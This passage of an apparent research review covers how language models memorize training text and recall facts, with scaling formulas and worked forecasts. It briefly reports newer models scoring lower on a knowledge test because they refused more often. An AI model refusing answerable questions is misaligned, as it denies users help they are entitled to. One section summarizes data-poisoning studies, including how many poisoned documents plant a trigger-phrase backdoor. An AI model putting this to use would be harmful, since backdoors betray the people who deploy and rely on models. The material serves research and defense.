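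One explanation is that a better model of English has less to memorize in an English passage. But Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found a similar effect where there was no language to learn. They trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 binary digits. The *k*th most common sequence appeared with probability proportional to 1/*k*, as in Zipf's law. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted its digits with 90 percent accuracy.

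The models memorized rarer sequences later in training, but after fewer exposures. In models with 12 layers, the number of exposures needed for the sequence of rank *k* was proportional to

*k*^(−0.7).

The model needed only about a fifth as many exposures to memorize a sequence ten times rarer than another. Because the rarer sequence appeared a tenth as often, memorizing it still took about twice as long. This pattern held only down to a certain frequency rank, and it extended to rarer sequences in larger models.

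To check that this came from practice, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences partway through training. Accuracy dropped to chance, as expected, but then recovered much faster than it had first risen. The largest of their one-layer models memorized some of the new sequences after one exposure. The models had apparently learned a general way of telling sequences apart that they could reuse on new ones.

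This is consistent with the finding that Pythia models rarely memorize a passage from one exposure, because a hundred random binary digits contain only about as much information as six tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. But it suggests that a copy-count threshold measured early in training may be too high for text that appears near the end.

### What heavy repetition costs

Repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text it has not seen. Chudnovsky and colleagues trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, and repeated documents made up 10 percent of the training tokens in every run. These ranged from a large group of documents repeated a few times to a small group repeated many times.

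The loss on new text was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. It peaked at about 155 repeats of a 4.5-million-token group for the 344-million-parameter model, and at about 1,400 repeats of a 50,000-token group for the 34-million-parameter model. A few repeats of a large group are almost as useful as fresh text, and a model can memorize a tiny group without using much capacity. Between these extremes, the group is large enough to take up capacity and repeated often enough for the model to memorize it.

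The same peak appears in a simple form of linear regression where the learner is given only some of the variables that determine the answer, and the hidden ones act as noise. The noise in independent examples partly cancels out, but *r* copies of one example have the same noise. A repeated example therefore counts *r* times as evidence and *r*² times as noise in the formula for the expected error.

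The highest loss in each set of runs was only 1.0 to 4.2 percent above that of a model trained without repetition. But loss falls slowly as developers add compute, so even a small increase in loss offsets the benefit of a lot of compute. At its worst, the 344-million-parameter model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on about two thirds of the compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues based this conversion from loss to compute on only six training runs, and they are more certain that the peak in loss exists than of exactly how much compute it offsets.

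They also fitted a formula for the most harmful number of repeats in a model with *N* parameters:

*R* = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × *N*^(−0.96).

For 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 7 repeats, but this extrapolates to a model 23 times larger than any they tested. By about 60 billion parameters, it gives less than one repeat, which is meaningless. Hubble's insertions made up at most 0.08 percent of the training tokens, and Wei and colleagues found no loss of general ability.

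Developers with too little good text often follow a rule of thumb that they can train on it about four times before the returns shrink. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, found gains from far more passes. To measure how long a 100-million-parameter model retains training text, they first compared its loss on earlier training text with its loss on unseen text. Most of the gap disappeared after another 1 to 5 billion tokens of training.

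They then trained a model of the same size on 800 million tokens of mathematics, repeated in the same order, and mixed in general web text to space out the repeats. When one pass through the mixture took 850 million tokens, accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes. With 950 million tokens the peak came after about 125 passes, and with 1.6 billion after about 175. Doubling the length of a pass beyond that made little difference.

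Spacing may explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' worst case for the 344-million-parameter model, each document was repeated 155 times over 6.9 billion tokens, so its copies were only about 44 million tokens apart on average. The model probably still retained much of each document when the next copy arrived.

But the researchers also studied different questions. Chudnovsky and colleagues compared repeated text with fresh text and measured the effect on general prediction. Zuo and colleagues asked how long reusing a scarce collection keeps helping, and measured mathematical skill. Zuo's group tested only one subject and one model size, and their longer passes contained a smaller share of mathematics, which could have affected the results. A developer with plenty of fresh text has little reason to repeat a document 100 times.

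### Reading the figures for 4 copies and for 64

Suppose a developer trains a model like the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on 500 billion tokens, and the corpus contains 4 copies of one book passage and 64 of another. The score for 4 copies is 0.556, meaning the loss would be lower on a random passage with 4 copies than on a random passage absent from the data about 56 times in 100. The model trained without the insertions scored 0.486 on the same comparison, so the copies probably had a small effect. The effect is far too small to establish that any particular passage was in the training data. The model is also unlikely to recite the passage, since 4 copies produced no significant increase in exact matches for Wikipedia passages even in the model trained on 100 billion tokens, which memorized more.

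The score for 64 copies is 0.996, so an auditor who chose the passage with the lower loss would identify the training passage in 249 of 250 such pairs. The developer should assume that the model might also be able to recite the passage, although the score does not give the probability of that. After 64 exposures, Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model recited 8,000 tokens perfectly for 131 of 500 excerpts, although its corpus was much smaller and the excerpts were always at the start of the window. The developer should test the passage with several prompts, including its opening words, and delete most of the copies if recitation would be harmful.

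With a 1-billion-parameter model, the scores would be 0.504 for the 4 copies and 0.730 for the 64 copies. The test could not detect the 4 copies, and it would give an auditor only a moderately reliable guess about the 64.

Before using either set of figures, the developer should look for near-copies. A passage with 4 exact copies might also have 100 near-copies in which a tenth of the tokens differ. Shilov and colleagues estimated that each of these is worth at least 0.6 of an exact copy. If these fractions can be summed, the passage has the equivalent of at least 4 + 0.6 × 100 = 64 exact copies.

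## Predicting which facts a model will learn

A model can sometimes recite a passage and still fail to answer questions about it, so a developer needs to forecast factual recall separately from recitation. That forecast depends on how much information the model can store and how much of that capacity goes to a particular fact rather than to the rest of the corpus.

### How much a model can store

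Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by training models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random from fixed lists. A model can't infer these details from the rest of the text, so it can give them reliably only if it has stored them.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. With 2 pronouns, 67,200 birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, the details of one person come to

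log₂(2 × 67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47.6 bits.

To find how many of these bits a model has learned, Allen-Zhu and Li added up its loss on the tokens that give the details, ignoring filler such as "was born on". This loss, converted to bits, is the model's remaining uncertainty, and subtracting it from 47.6 gives the number of bits the model has stored. For example, a model that has narrowed someone's employer down to two equally likely companies has learned log₂(263/2), or about 7 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li counted the bits for names in a similar way and divided the combined total by the number of parameters.

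After 1,000 exposures to each person, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. At 2 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, enough for the details of about 290 million such people if names are left out. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this exceeds the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter, which would reduce the total to 7 billion bits. Both totals are extrapolations, because the largest model Allen-Zhu and Li trained had 0.5 billion parameters, one-fourteenth as many.

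Changing the model's design had little effect on capacity at 1,000 exposures. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The 2-bit figure is a best case, because the training text contained only the biographies being tested. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained models on mixtures in which seven eighths of the tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, who each appeared rarely. With 100 exposures to each person of interest, the model stored about a twentieth as much about them as it did without the extra text. With 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less than the model trained with 100 exposures and no extra text. The extra text did no harm when it covered just 1,000 people, repeated many times. Starting each useful biography with a special marker, as a web address might identify a Wikipedia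 page, reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

### Competition for capacity

Mixing facts with ordinary web text can stop a model from learning them at all. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web pages and varied the *mixing ratio*, the share of training tokens that came from biographies. They reworded each biography every time it appeared. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and required an exact answer.

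A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies recalled almost nothing at mixing ratios of 25 percent or less, and improved steadily only above 30 percent. When the ratio rose from 30 to 40 percent, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies rose from near zero to 80 percent. Increasing the model's size at a fixed ratio produced a similar jump. The researchers found sharp thresholds in the mixing ratio for models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

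Longer training helped little below the threshold. Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens at a mixing ratio of 20 percent, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy stayed near zero. The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. If each held about 47 bits, all 320,000 would need 15 million bits, and at 2 bits per parameter the model could store 140 million.

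Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A packer with a weight limit should choose the items with the most value per kilogram. Likewise, a model that can store only *M* bits should use each bit where it lowers the average loss most.

Suppose a fraction *f* of a model's predictions are about a particular biographical fact. Each bit the model stores about that fact, from the first to the last, saves one bit of loss every time the fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by *f* bits.

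Web text has diminishing returns, because a model first learns the patterns that help most. Its loss on web text falls with capacity roughly as

*C* + *A* × *M*^(−*α*),

where *C* is the loss that no model can avoid, *A* is a constant, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly larger models improve. The value of one more bit is the slope of this curve, *αA* × *M*^(−*α*−1), which shrinks as *M* grows.

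In a small model, the next bit is always worth more when spent on web text, so the best strategy is to store no biographies at all. As models get larger, the value of the next bit of web text falls until it equals *f*. Beyond that point the biographies are the better use of space, and because they all appear equally often, they all become worth storing at the same model size. Setting the two values equal gives the threshold frequency for a small mixing ratio:

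*f*_thres ∝ 1 / *M*^(*α*+1).

Here *f*_thres is the lowest frequency at which the model learns the fact, *M* is the model's capacity, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers assume that capacity is proportional to the model's number of parameters. Longer training adds exposures without changing *f*, which is why it did not help the model learn the biographies that appeared 3,000 times.

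This argument describes the best possible allocation but does not explain how training arrives at it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) observed a likely mechanism in small artificial networks. A narrow network encoded a rare task after training on an example of it, then lost it to updates from common tasks before the next example arrived.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues gave 10,000 biographies a wide range of frequencies and measured the frequency below which accuracy fell under 80 percent in models of different sizes. They estimated from the loss on web text that *α* was 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. A model with ten times as many parameters should learn facts about 14 times rarer by the measured exponent, or 19 times rarer by the predicted one.

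They also tested released models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views as a proxy for frequency. Larger models generally reached 60 percent accuracy on less popular subjects. Within each family, the popularity required fell roughly as a power law of model size, though the slopes differed between families. Real facts vary in difficulty and wording, so a model is unlikely to learn a whole subject at once, the way models learned the biographies.

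As with verbatim memorization, a test on a small model cannot show that a larger one will fail to learn something. Small changes in the data can matter as much as model size. In one experiment with a 410-million-parameter model, Gu and colleagues discarded half of the biographies without changing the mixing ratio, so each remaining biography appeared twice as often. Accuracy rose from near zero to 37 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent of the biographies, accuracy was near zero.

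### Recall in real models

Released models show a smoother pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service compared the details with library databases, and a language model judged whether each reference was relevant. These two measures gave a score from 0 to 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the best fit was

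score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19).

*P* is the number of parameters in billions. *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, an index of scholarly literature, and is a proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

The formula explains 60 percent of the variance across 384 combinations of model and topic, compared with 42 percent for size alone. At the bottom of the curve, models repeat a few stock answers. Eight of the nine political science references from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

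In this formula, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score as much as a roughly 1,650-fold increase in *S* (10^(1.48/0.46) ≈ 1,650). In Gu and colleagues' formula, a tenfold larger model makes up for a fact being only 14 to 19 times rarer. The results probably differ because *S* counts a topic's papers, and a topic with more papers has more references to learn but doesn't necessarily repeat each one more often. Citation counts are a closer measure of how often a single reference appears. The correct references from Llama 3.1 had a median of 2,419 citations for the 8-billion-parameter model and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model, so the larger model was recalling more obscure papers.

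The questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cover a wider range of subjects, including founding dates, geography and the work of individual researchers. Li sorted 1,400 questions by obscurity into seven levels and fitted a line to the results of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and the line explained 91 percent of the variance in accuracy.

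This fit is tighter than Smith and colleagues' partly because each of Li's scores averages about 1,300 questions, while each of theirs covers at most ten references. When Smith and colleagues averaged over topics, size alone explained 79 percent of the variation. Li also sorted the questions using six models of increasing size and dropped those that a smaller model answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which removed some of the cases where size is a poor predictor.

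The average also hides large differences between difficulty levels. A model ten times larger scored only 7 points higher on the easiest questions, which most models could already answer, and 2 points higher on the hardest, which few could. On the fourth level, it scored 30 points higher. A forecast for a particular fact therefore has to account for how obscure the fact is.

Newer models had no clear advantage over older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not statistically significant. Better training methods have improved small models' reasoning much faster than this, but apparently have not improved their storage of facts. For *mixtures of experts*, which use only part of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number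 in use.

Refusals are one reason such forecasts fail. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 61.9 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 71.1 percent for the older Opus 4.5. Li attributes such declines mainly to more frequent refusals, so a low score may not reflect missing knowledge. Even among open models, size does not always predict recall. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scored like a model with about 18 billion.

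Predictions can also go wrong by treating a subject's fame as the frequency of every fact about it. Many texts mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. For prominent places and institutions, models gave the right name in 73 percent of cases and the right founding or opening year in 47 percent. For obscure ones, the figures were 30 and 26 percent. Names can also be ambiguous. After controlling for citations, Li found that models recognized 23 percent of researchers with common East Asian surnames and 45 percent of those with uniquely spelled names.

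What a model already knows affects what it learns from new text. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (January 2026) continued the pretraining of several models on documents with updated facts. The strongest predictor of whether a model learned an update was how often its subject had appeared before.

Models improved briefly on well-known subjects and then declined, and they learned little or nothing about obscure ones. When the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 epochs, its loss on the documents fell and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five epochs and then collapsed. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning the facts in a text.

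### Facts that appear only once

The number of facts that appear only once in the training data helps predict how often a model will make up facts. Kalai and Vempala first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. The *singleton rate* is then 20 percent. Alan Turing found that the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new, so about 20 percent of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the corpus.

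Nothing about a name reveals a birthday, so a guess about one of these people will be wrong 364 times in 365. A base model learns to imitate its training text, which means that it states birthdays about as often as the text does. It will therefore give a wrong date for roughly 20 percent of birthday questions. The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*.

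Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training statements, and *δ* measures *miscalibration*, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the training data. In the example, *E* is 364 and *N* is 100 million, so the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − *δ*, or 18 percent minus *δ*. With only 10,000 statements, the third term would be 0.90, too large for the formula to give a useful floor.

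The floor applies to every learner, even one that remembers every birthday in the corpus, because the errors come from the birthdays that are missing. It therefore does not show whether a model retains a fact after one exposure. The results on capacity and thresholds suggest that a model usually will not.

The proof assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each has only one wording, that the training data contains no errors, and that the questions come from the same distribution as the training statements. Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data and multiple wordings to raise the error rate. Patterns lower it, since a model can often infer where someone was born from their nationality and language.

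The floor also depends on calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to keep *δ* small, but post-training can change this by teaching the model to say "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which score only accuracy discourage such answers by rewarding guesses.

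Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model that produces statements absent from its training data will very probably produce false ones, whether or not it is calibrated. They assume that true statements are rare among all possible statements, and that the training data does not indicate which unseen statements are true.

In simulations reported in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6 percent of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved the rate of false statements.

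To estimate the singleton rate, an auditor has to group different wordings of the same fact, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) does in its statement of the theory. Otherwise a fact that appears in five wordings would count as five facts seen once each.

### Why varied wordings help

A paraphrase contributes only a fraction as much as an exact copy to verbatim memorization, but it usually contributes more than a copy to factual recall. Allen-Zhu and Li compared models trained on biographies reworded at each exposure with models trained on fixed biographies repeated 1,000 times. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter, although the models trained on fixed text stored slightly less, apparently because they used some capacity to memorize sentence structure.

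The models differed much more in whether they could use what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li took each model that had seen the biographies in varied wordings, trained it to answer questions about half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. These models could use nearly all the facts they had stored to answer, except when they were close to their storage capacity. In an earlier study by the same researchers, models trained on biographies with fixed wording could reproduce the text but answered almost none of the questions.

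A likely reason is that a fixed text contains many cues besides the person's name. If the sentence about Anya Forger's employer always follows the same sentence about her degree, the model can learn to predict the employer from that earlier sentence. A question about her employer contains her name but not the earlier sentence, so that cue is missing. When the wording and order keep changing, her name is the only cue that reliably predicts the answer. This would also explain why the Hubble models did so much worse when prompted with only a name.

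Rewriting the training text does not seem to use up much of a model's capacity. When Allen-Zhu and Li had a language model write 40 versions of each biography and trained on them 25 times, capacity was only slightly below 2 bits per parameter, even though the rewrites added irrelevant details.

Short rewrites also help by raising a fact's frequency. Gu and colleagues continued pretraining a 410-million-parameter model on a mixture that included Wikipedia biographies. They added one-line summaries with a person's name, birth date and occupation, while keeping the overall mixing ratio fixed. When the summaries amounted to 10 percent of the original biographies' tokens, each fact appeared about twice as often and the model learned four times as many. At 30 percent, it learned 20 times as many. This experiment cannot separate the effect of new wording from the effect of higher frequency.

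An auditor should record both how often a fact appears and how many distinct wordings it has. Common facts usually have many wordings. A rare fact may come from a single page that other sites have copied, and a model might then be able to recite the page but not answer a question about the fact.

### A worked prediction

Smith and colleagues' formula can predict how well small and large models will recall references on common, moderately common and rare topics. For an 8-billion-parameter model and the topic of voter turnout, which has 10,283 works in OpenAlex, the formula gives σ(1.48 × 0.90 + 0.46 × 4.01 − 5.19) = σ(−2.01) = 0.12.

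| Topic | Works in OpenAlex | Predicted score, 8 billion parameters | Predicted score, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1,222,665 | 0.26 | 0.81 |
| Voter turnout | 10,283 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas | 32 | 0.04 | 0.35 |

Each model chose which ten references to give, and probably chose those it knew best, so these scores are not probabilities of recalling a particular paper. The formula's errors are also large, typically about 0.11 where it predicted low scores and 0.20 where it predicted high ones. Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 had average scores of 0.32 and 0.05 across all the topics, though both models have 8 billion parameters.

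DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture of experts with 1.6 trillion parameters, was not among the 16 models used to fit the formula, so it can serve as a rough check. It scored 0.90 on climate change, where the formula predicts 0.91, and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas, where the formula predicts 0.56.

The threshold formula is more suitable if a developer has counted how often the data states a single fact. Suppose, for illustration, that a test with invented facts shows that a 1-billion-parameter model learns those that appear at least once per 20 million tokens. A 10-billion-parameter model should then learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer, down to about one appearance per 280 to 380 million tokens.

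| Fact | Statements in 1 trillion tokens | Frequency | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | Learned | Learned |
| Middling | 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | Not learned | Learned |
| Rare | 50 | 1 in 20 billion | Not learned | Not learned |

The middling fact is the hardest to predict. Its frequency is only about three or four times the larger model's threshold, and 10,000 statements may be an overcount if many of them only mention the right names close together. A model would need roughly 220 to 400 billion parameters to learn the rare fact, according to the formula. This estimate extrapolates far beyond Gu and colleagues' experiments and assumes that the model trains long enough to learn everything worth storing, which may not be possible with 50 exposures.

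## Deciding whether the number of copies, their share or their timing matters

The forecasts for verbatim memorization start from the number of copies, while those for factual recall start from how often a fact appears per token. The difference matters whenever the corpus changes size. Suppose a developer has tested a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, including 200 copies of some text, and now plans a run on 5 trillion tokens with the same 200 copies. If what a model learns depends on the count, the old result still applies, but if it depends on the share, the 200 copies will have only the effect that 40 would have had in the first run.

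### Two results that seem to conflict

Wei and colleagues found that memorization in the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models rose more slowly with the number of copies when the training corpus was five times larger. This held for nearly every task, whether the texts were passages, biographies or test questions. They call this effect dilution and recommend using it to protect sensitive text.

They conclude that the risk depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their experiment shows that the number of copies is not enough to predict memorization, but leaves open whether the share is. A closer test would compare texts with 16 copies in the smaller corpus to texts with 64 copies in the larger one, because their shares differ by only a fifth. If only the share mattered, both groups should be memorized at almost the same rate.

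In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reached what looks like the opposite result for backdoors. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, and scattered a fixed number of poisoned documents through the data. From these documents, the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which researchers can measure without post-training.

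The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that the "Chinchilla" scaling law estimates will produce the best model for a given amount of compute. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, about 22 times as many as the smallest model's 12 billion. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and double the Chinchilla amount. They tested each setting with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models in total.

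The backdoor failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the output's *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 means noticeable gibberish, and with 250 or 500 documents the increase was above 200 at every size. Halving or doubling the amount of clean data also made little difference.

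The number of documents needed is between 100 and 250 for each model, so these results do not establish that it is exactly constant. They do rule out the idea that models need a fixed share of the training data. Even if the smallest model needed just over 100 documents and the largest needed all 250, the required share would still have fallen almost ninefold.

The count also mattered most in *fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on a much smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same result.

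### Larger models remember for longer

In the main poisoning runs, the models grew along with their corpora, whereas Wei and colleagues enlarged the corpus but kept the model the same size. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested both situations with the same kind of text, multiple-choice test questions. They inserted the questions into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters, then compared accuracy on them with accuracy on similar questions the models had never seen.

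The effect of a given number of copies depended on model size and the amount of training data. Four copies of a question in a 7-billion-token corpus raised accuracy by 5 percentage points in a 124-million-parameter model and by 20 points in a 1.6-billion-parameter one. Twelve copies raised the 124-million-parameter model's accuracy by 18 points when it trained on twice the recommended number of tokens, but had no detectable effect when it trained on 15 times the recommended number.

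The table shows the gain in percentage points when model and corpus grew together.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 | 14.7 | 54.2 |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 | 25.2 | 50.8 |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 | 32.1 | 46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 | 30.3 | 43.3 |

Each question's share of the training data falls about 13-fold from the top row to the bottom, yet the gain from 4 or 12 copies more than doubles. The gain from 144 copies shrinks for a reason unrelated to share. Accuracy on unseen questions improved with model size, while every model already answered 95 to 96 percent of the questions repeated 144 times correctly.

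One cause is that larger models forget more slowly. Bordt and colleagues took partly trained OLMo models with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained them on each question four times, and then continued normal pretraining. The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters and needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to lose the same fraction of what it had gained from the questions. This comparison involves only two models.

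A simplified calculation shows how slower forgetting can turn a share rule into a count rule. Suppose that each copy leaves a trace in the model, and that the trace fades exponentially, to 37 percent of its strength after *τ* tokens. If *n* copies are spread evenly over *D* tokens, the traces left at the end of training add up to

*n* × (*τ*/*D*) × (1 − e^(−*D*/*τ*)).

When training is much longer than *τ*, the total is close to *nτ*/*D*, which is proportional to the share. The total depends only on *n* if *τ* grows in proportion to *D*, and it is close to *n* if the traces hardly fade during training. The table applies the formula to 16 copies, with invented values for *τ*.

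| Situation | Lifetime of a trace, *τ* | Corpus, *D* | Total left, in fresh copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20 billion tokens | 100 billion | 3.2 |
| Same model, larger corpus | 20 billion | 500 billion | 0.6 |
| Model five times larger, larger corpus | 100 billion | 500 billion | 3.2 |
| Small model, slow-fading trace | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 15.2 |
| Same, with larger corpus | 1,000 billion | 500 billion | 12.6 |

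Wei and colleagues' result resembles the change from the first row to the second, and the main poisoning runs resemble the change from the first to the third. The number of poisoned examples still decided the outcome in the half and double runs, where the clean data varied fourfold and the model stayed the same size, and in fine-tuning, where the clean data varied a hundredfold. Slower forgetting in larger models therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

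The last two rows suggest another explanation, that a backdoor fades slowly compared with the length of training. This is plausible for fine-tuning, which is short, but it is a conjecture for pretraining.

### Competition and measurement

A backdoor may also last because little other text in the corpus counteracts it. If the trigger phrase appears nowhere else, no other text trains the model to continue it differently. A passage or a fact, by contrast, consists of ordinary words, and training on other text keeps changing the model's predictions for those.

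The rule behind a simple backdoor also takes little capacity to store, and learning it improves the model's predictions over a long stretch of each poisoned document, while learning a birth date improves the prediction of only a few tokens. If training allocates capacity to whatever lowers the loss most, models would learn the backdoor at a much smaller share of the training data than a birth date. Neither the poisoning study nor Hubble tested this.

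There is evidence that one kind of material can follow both rules. Gu and colleagues measured how much training a 70-million-parameter model needed to recall a given fraction of invented biographies. While the biographies made up more than about 40 percent of the tokens, halving their share roughly doubled the training needed, so the required number of exposures stayed about the same. At smaller shares, the training needed grew exponentially or faster. The count therefore decided the outcome when the share was well above the 40 percent threshold, but the share itself mattered near or below it. Backdoors might have a threshold too, far below the shares in the poisoning study, but this is also a conjecture.

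The two studies measured different things, but this is a weaker explanation. Hubble tested for exact wording or particular answers, whereas the poisoning study tested for a general change in the output. A backdoor that raises perplexity by 200 could weaken considerably and still exceed the cut-off of 50. But the increase in perplexity was similar across model sizes, so the cut-off probably didn't obscure a strong effect of dilution.

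Two papers support parts of this account. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens and found that a planted behaviour took hold more strongly in larger models and survived later training. *SilentCall* (2026) varied count and share separately across 161 fine-tuning runs and found that the count decided whether a backdoor took hold. But the backdoor took about 750 to 1,000 examples, so the number needed depends on the behaviour.

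None of these experiments compares a backdoor with facts and passages under the same conditions. That would require putting all three into the same corpora, then varying model size and the amount of clean text separately.

### Early and late copies

Timing also affects memorization when the copies cluster in one part of training. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They inserted the copies during only one quarter of training for four models and only one half for the other two. The model that received the texts only in the first quarter showed no memorization of them at the end of training. The model that received them only in the last quarter memorized more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run.

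In checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were appearing in training, peaked when they stopped, and then declined. The researchers recommend placing sensitive text early in training.

The last-quarter result could come from late timing or from closer spacing, because confining 256 copies to the last quarter of the run also puts them about 100 million tokens apart instead of 390 million. Bordt and colleagues inserted copies at random points and found the largest effect for questions whose copies happened to be spread most evenly, and a smaller one for those whose copies fell mostly near the end. The clustering in their data was much milder, because it arose by chance. In both experiments, early copies had the least effect, but it is unclear whether late copies have more effect than evenly spaced ones.

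### How forgetting proceeds

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked forgetting step by step. They took OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters at several stages of pretraining and added passages about invented subjects to the data. Some passages appeared ten times, at intervals of 100 steps. The probability the models gave to the correct words jumped after each exposure, then fell.

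Let *R*(*t*) be the fraction of the gain that remains *t* steps after the peak that follows the last exposure. The measurements fitted

*R*(*t*₁) − *R*(*t*₂) ≈ *a* × log(*t*₂/*t*₁),

where *a* measures the speed of forgetting. According to this formula, a model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Forgetting is therefore fast at first and then slows, more sharply than in the exponential calculation above.

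Exact copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but their gains faded faster. In the 7-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, *a* was 0.25 for exact copies and 0.21 for paraphrases when the test used a sentence from the original passage. About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the remaining gains were similar for both.

The fitted line eventually reaches zero, so Chang and colleagues infer that there is a longest useful interval between exposures. If a fact appears at longer intervals, the model loses each gain before the next exposure, however long training continues. This is an extrapolation, but it would explain why a fact can have a threshold frequency even when the model has room to store it. The interval also depends on batch size. With batches one-sixteenth as large, the projected number of tokens before a gain disappeared was dozens of times smaller.

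The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, but no larger at later stages of pretraining. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Pythia models memorize longer passages later in training. The results may differ because Huang's group tested recitation and Chang's tested probabilities. If the jumps do stay the same size, late copies would matter mainly because the model has less time to forget them.

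Some forgetting comes from *weight decay*, a part of the training algorithm that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − *γλ*, where the learning rate *γ* sets the size of each update and *λ* is a constant. The product of these factors over all later steps is the fraction of an early update that remains at the end.

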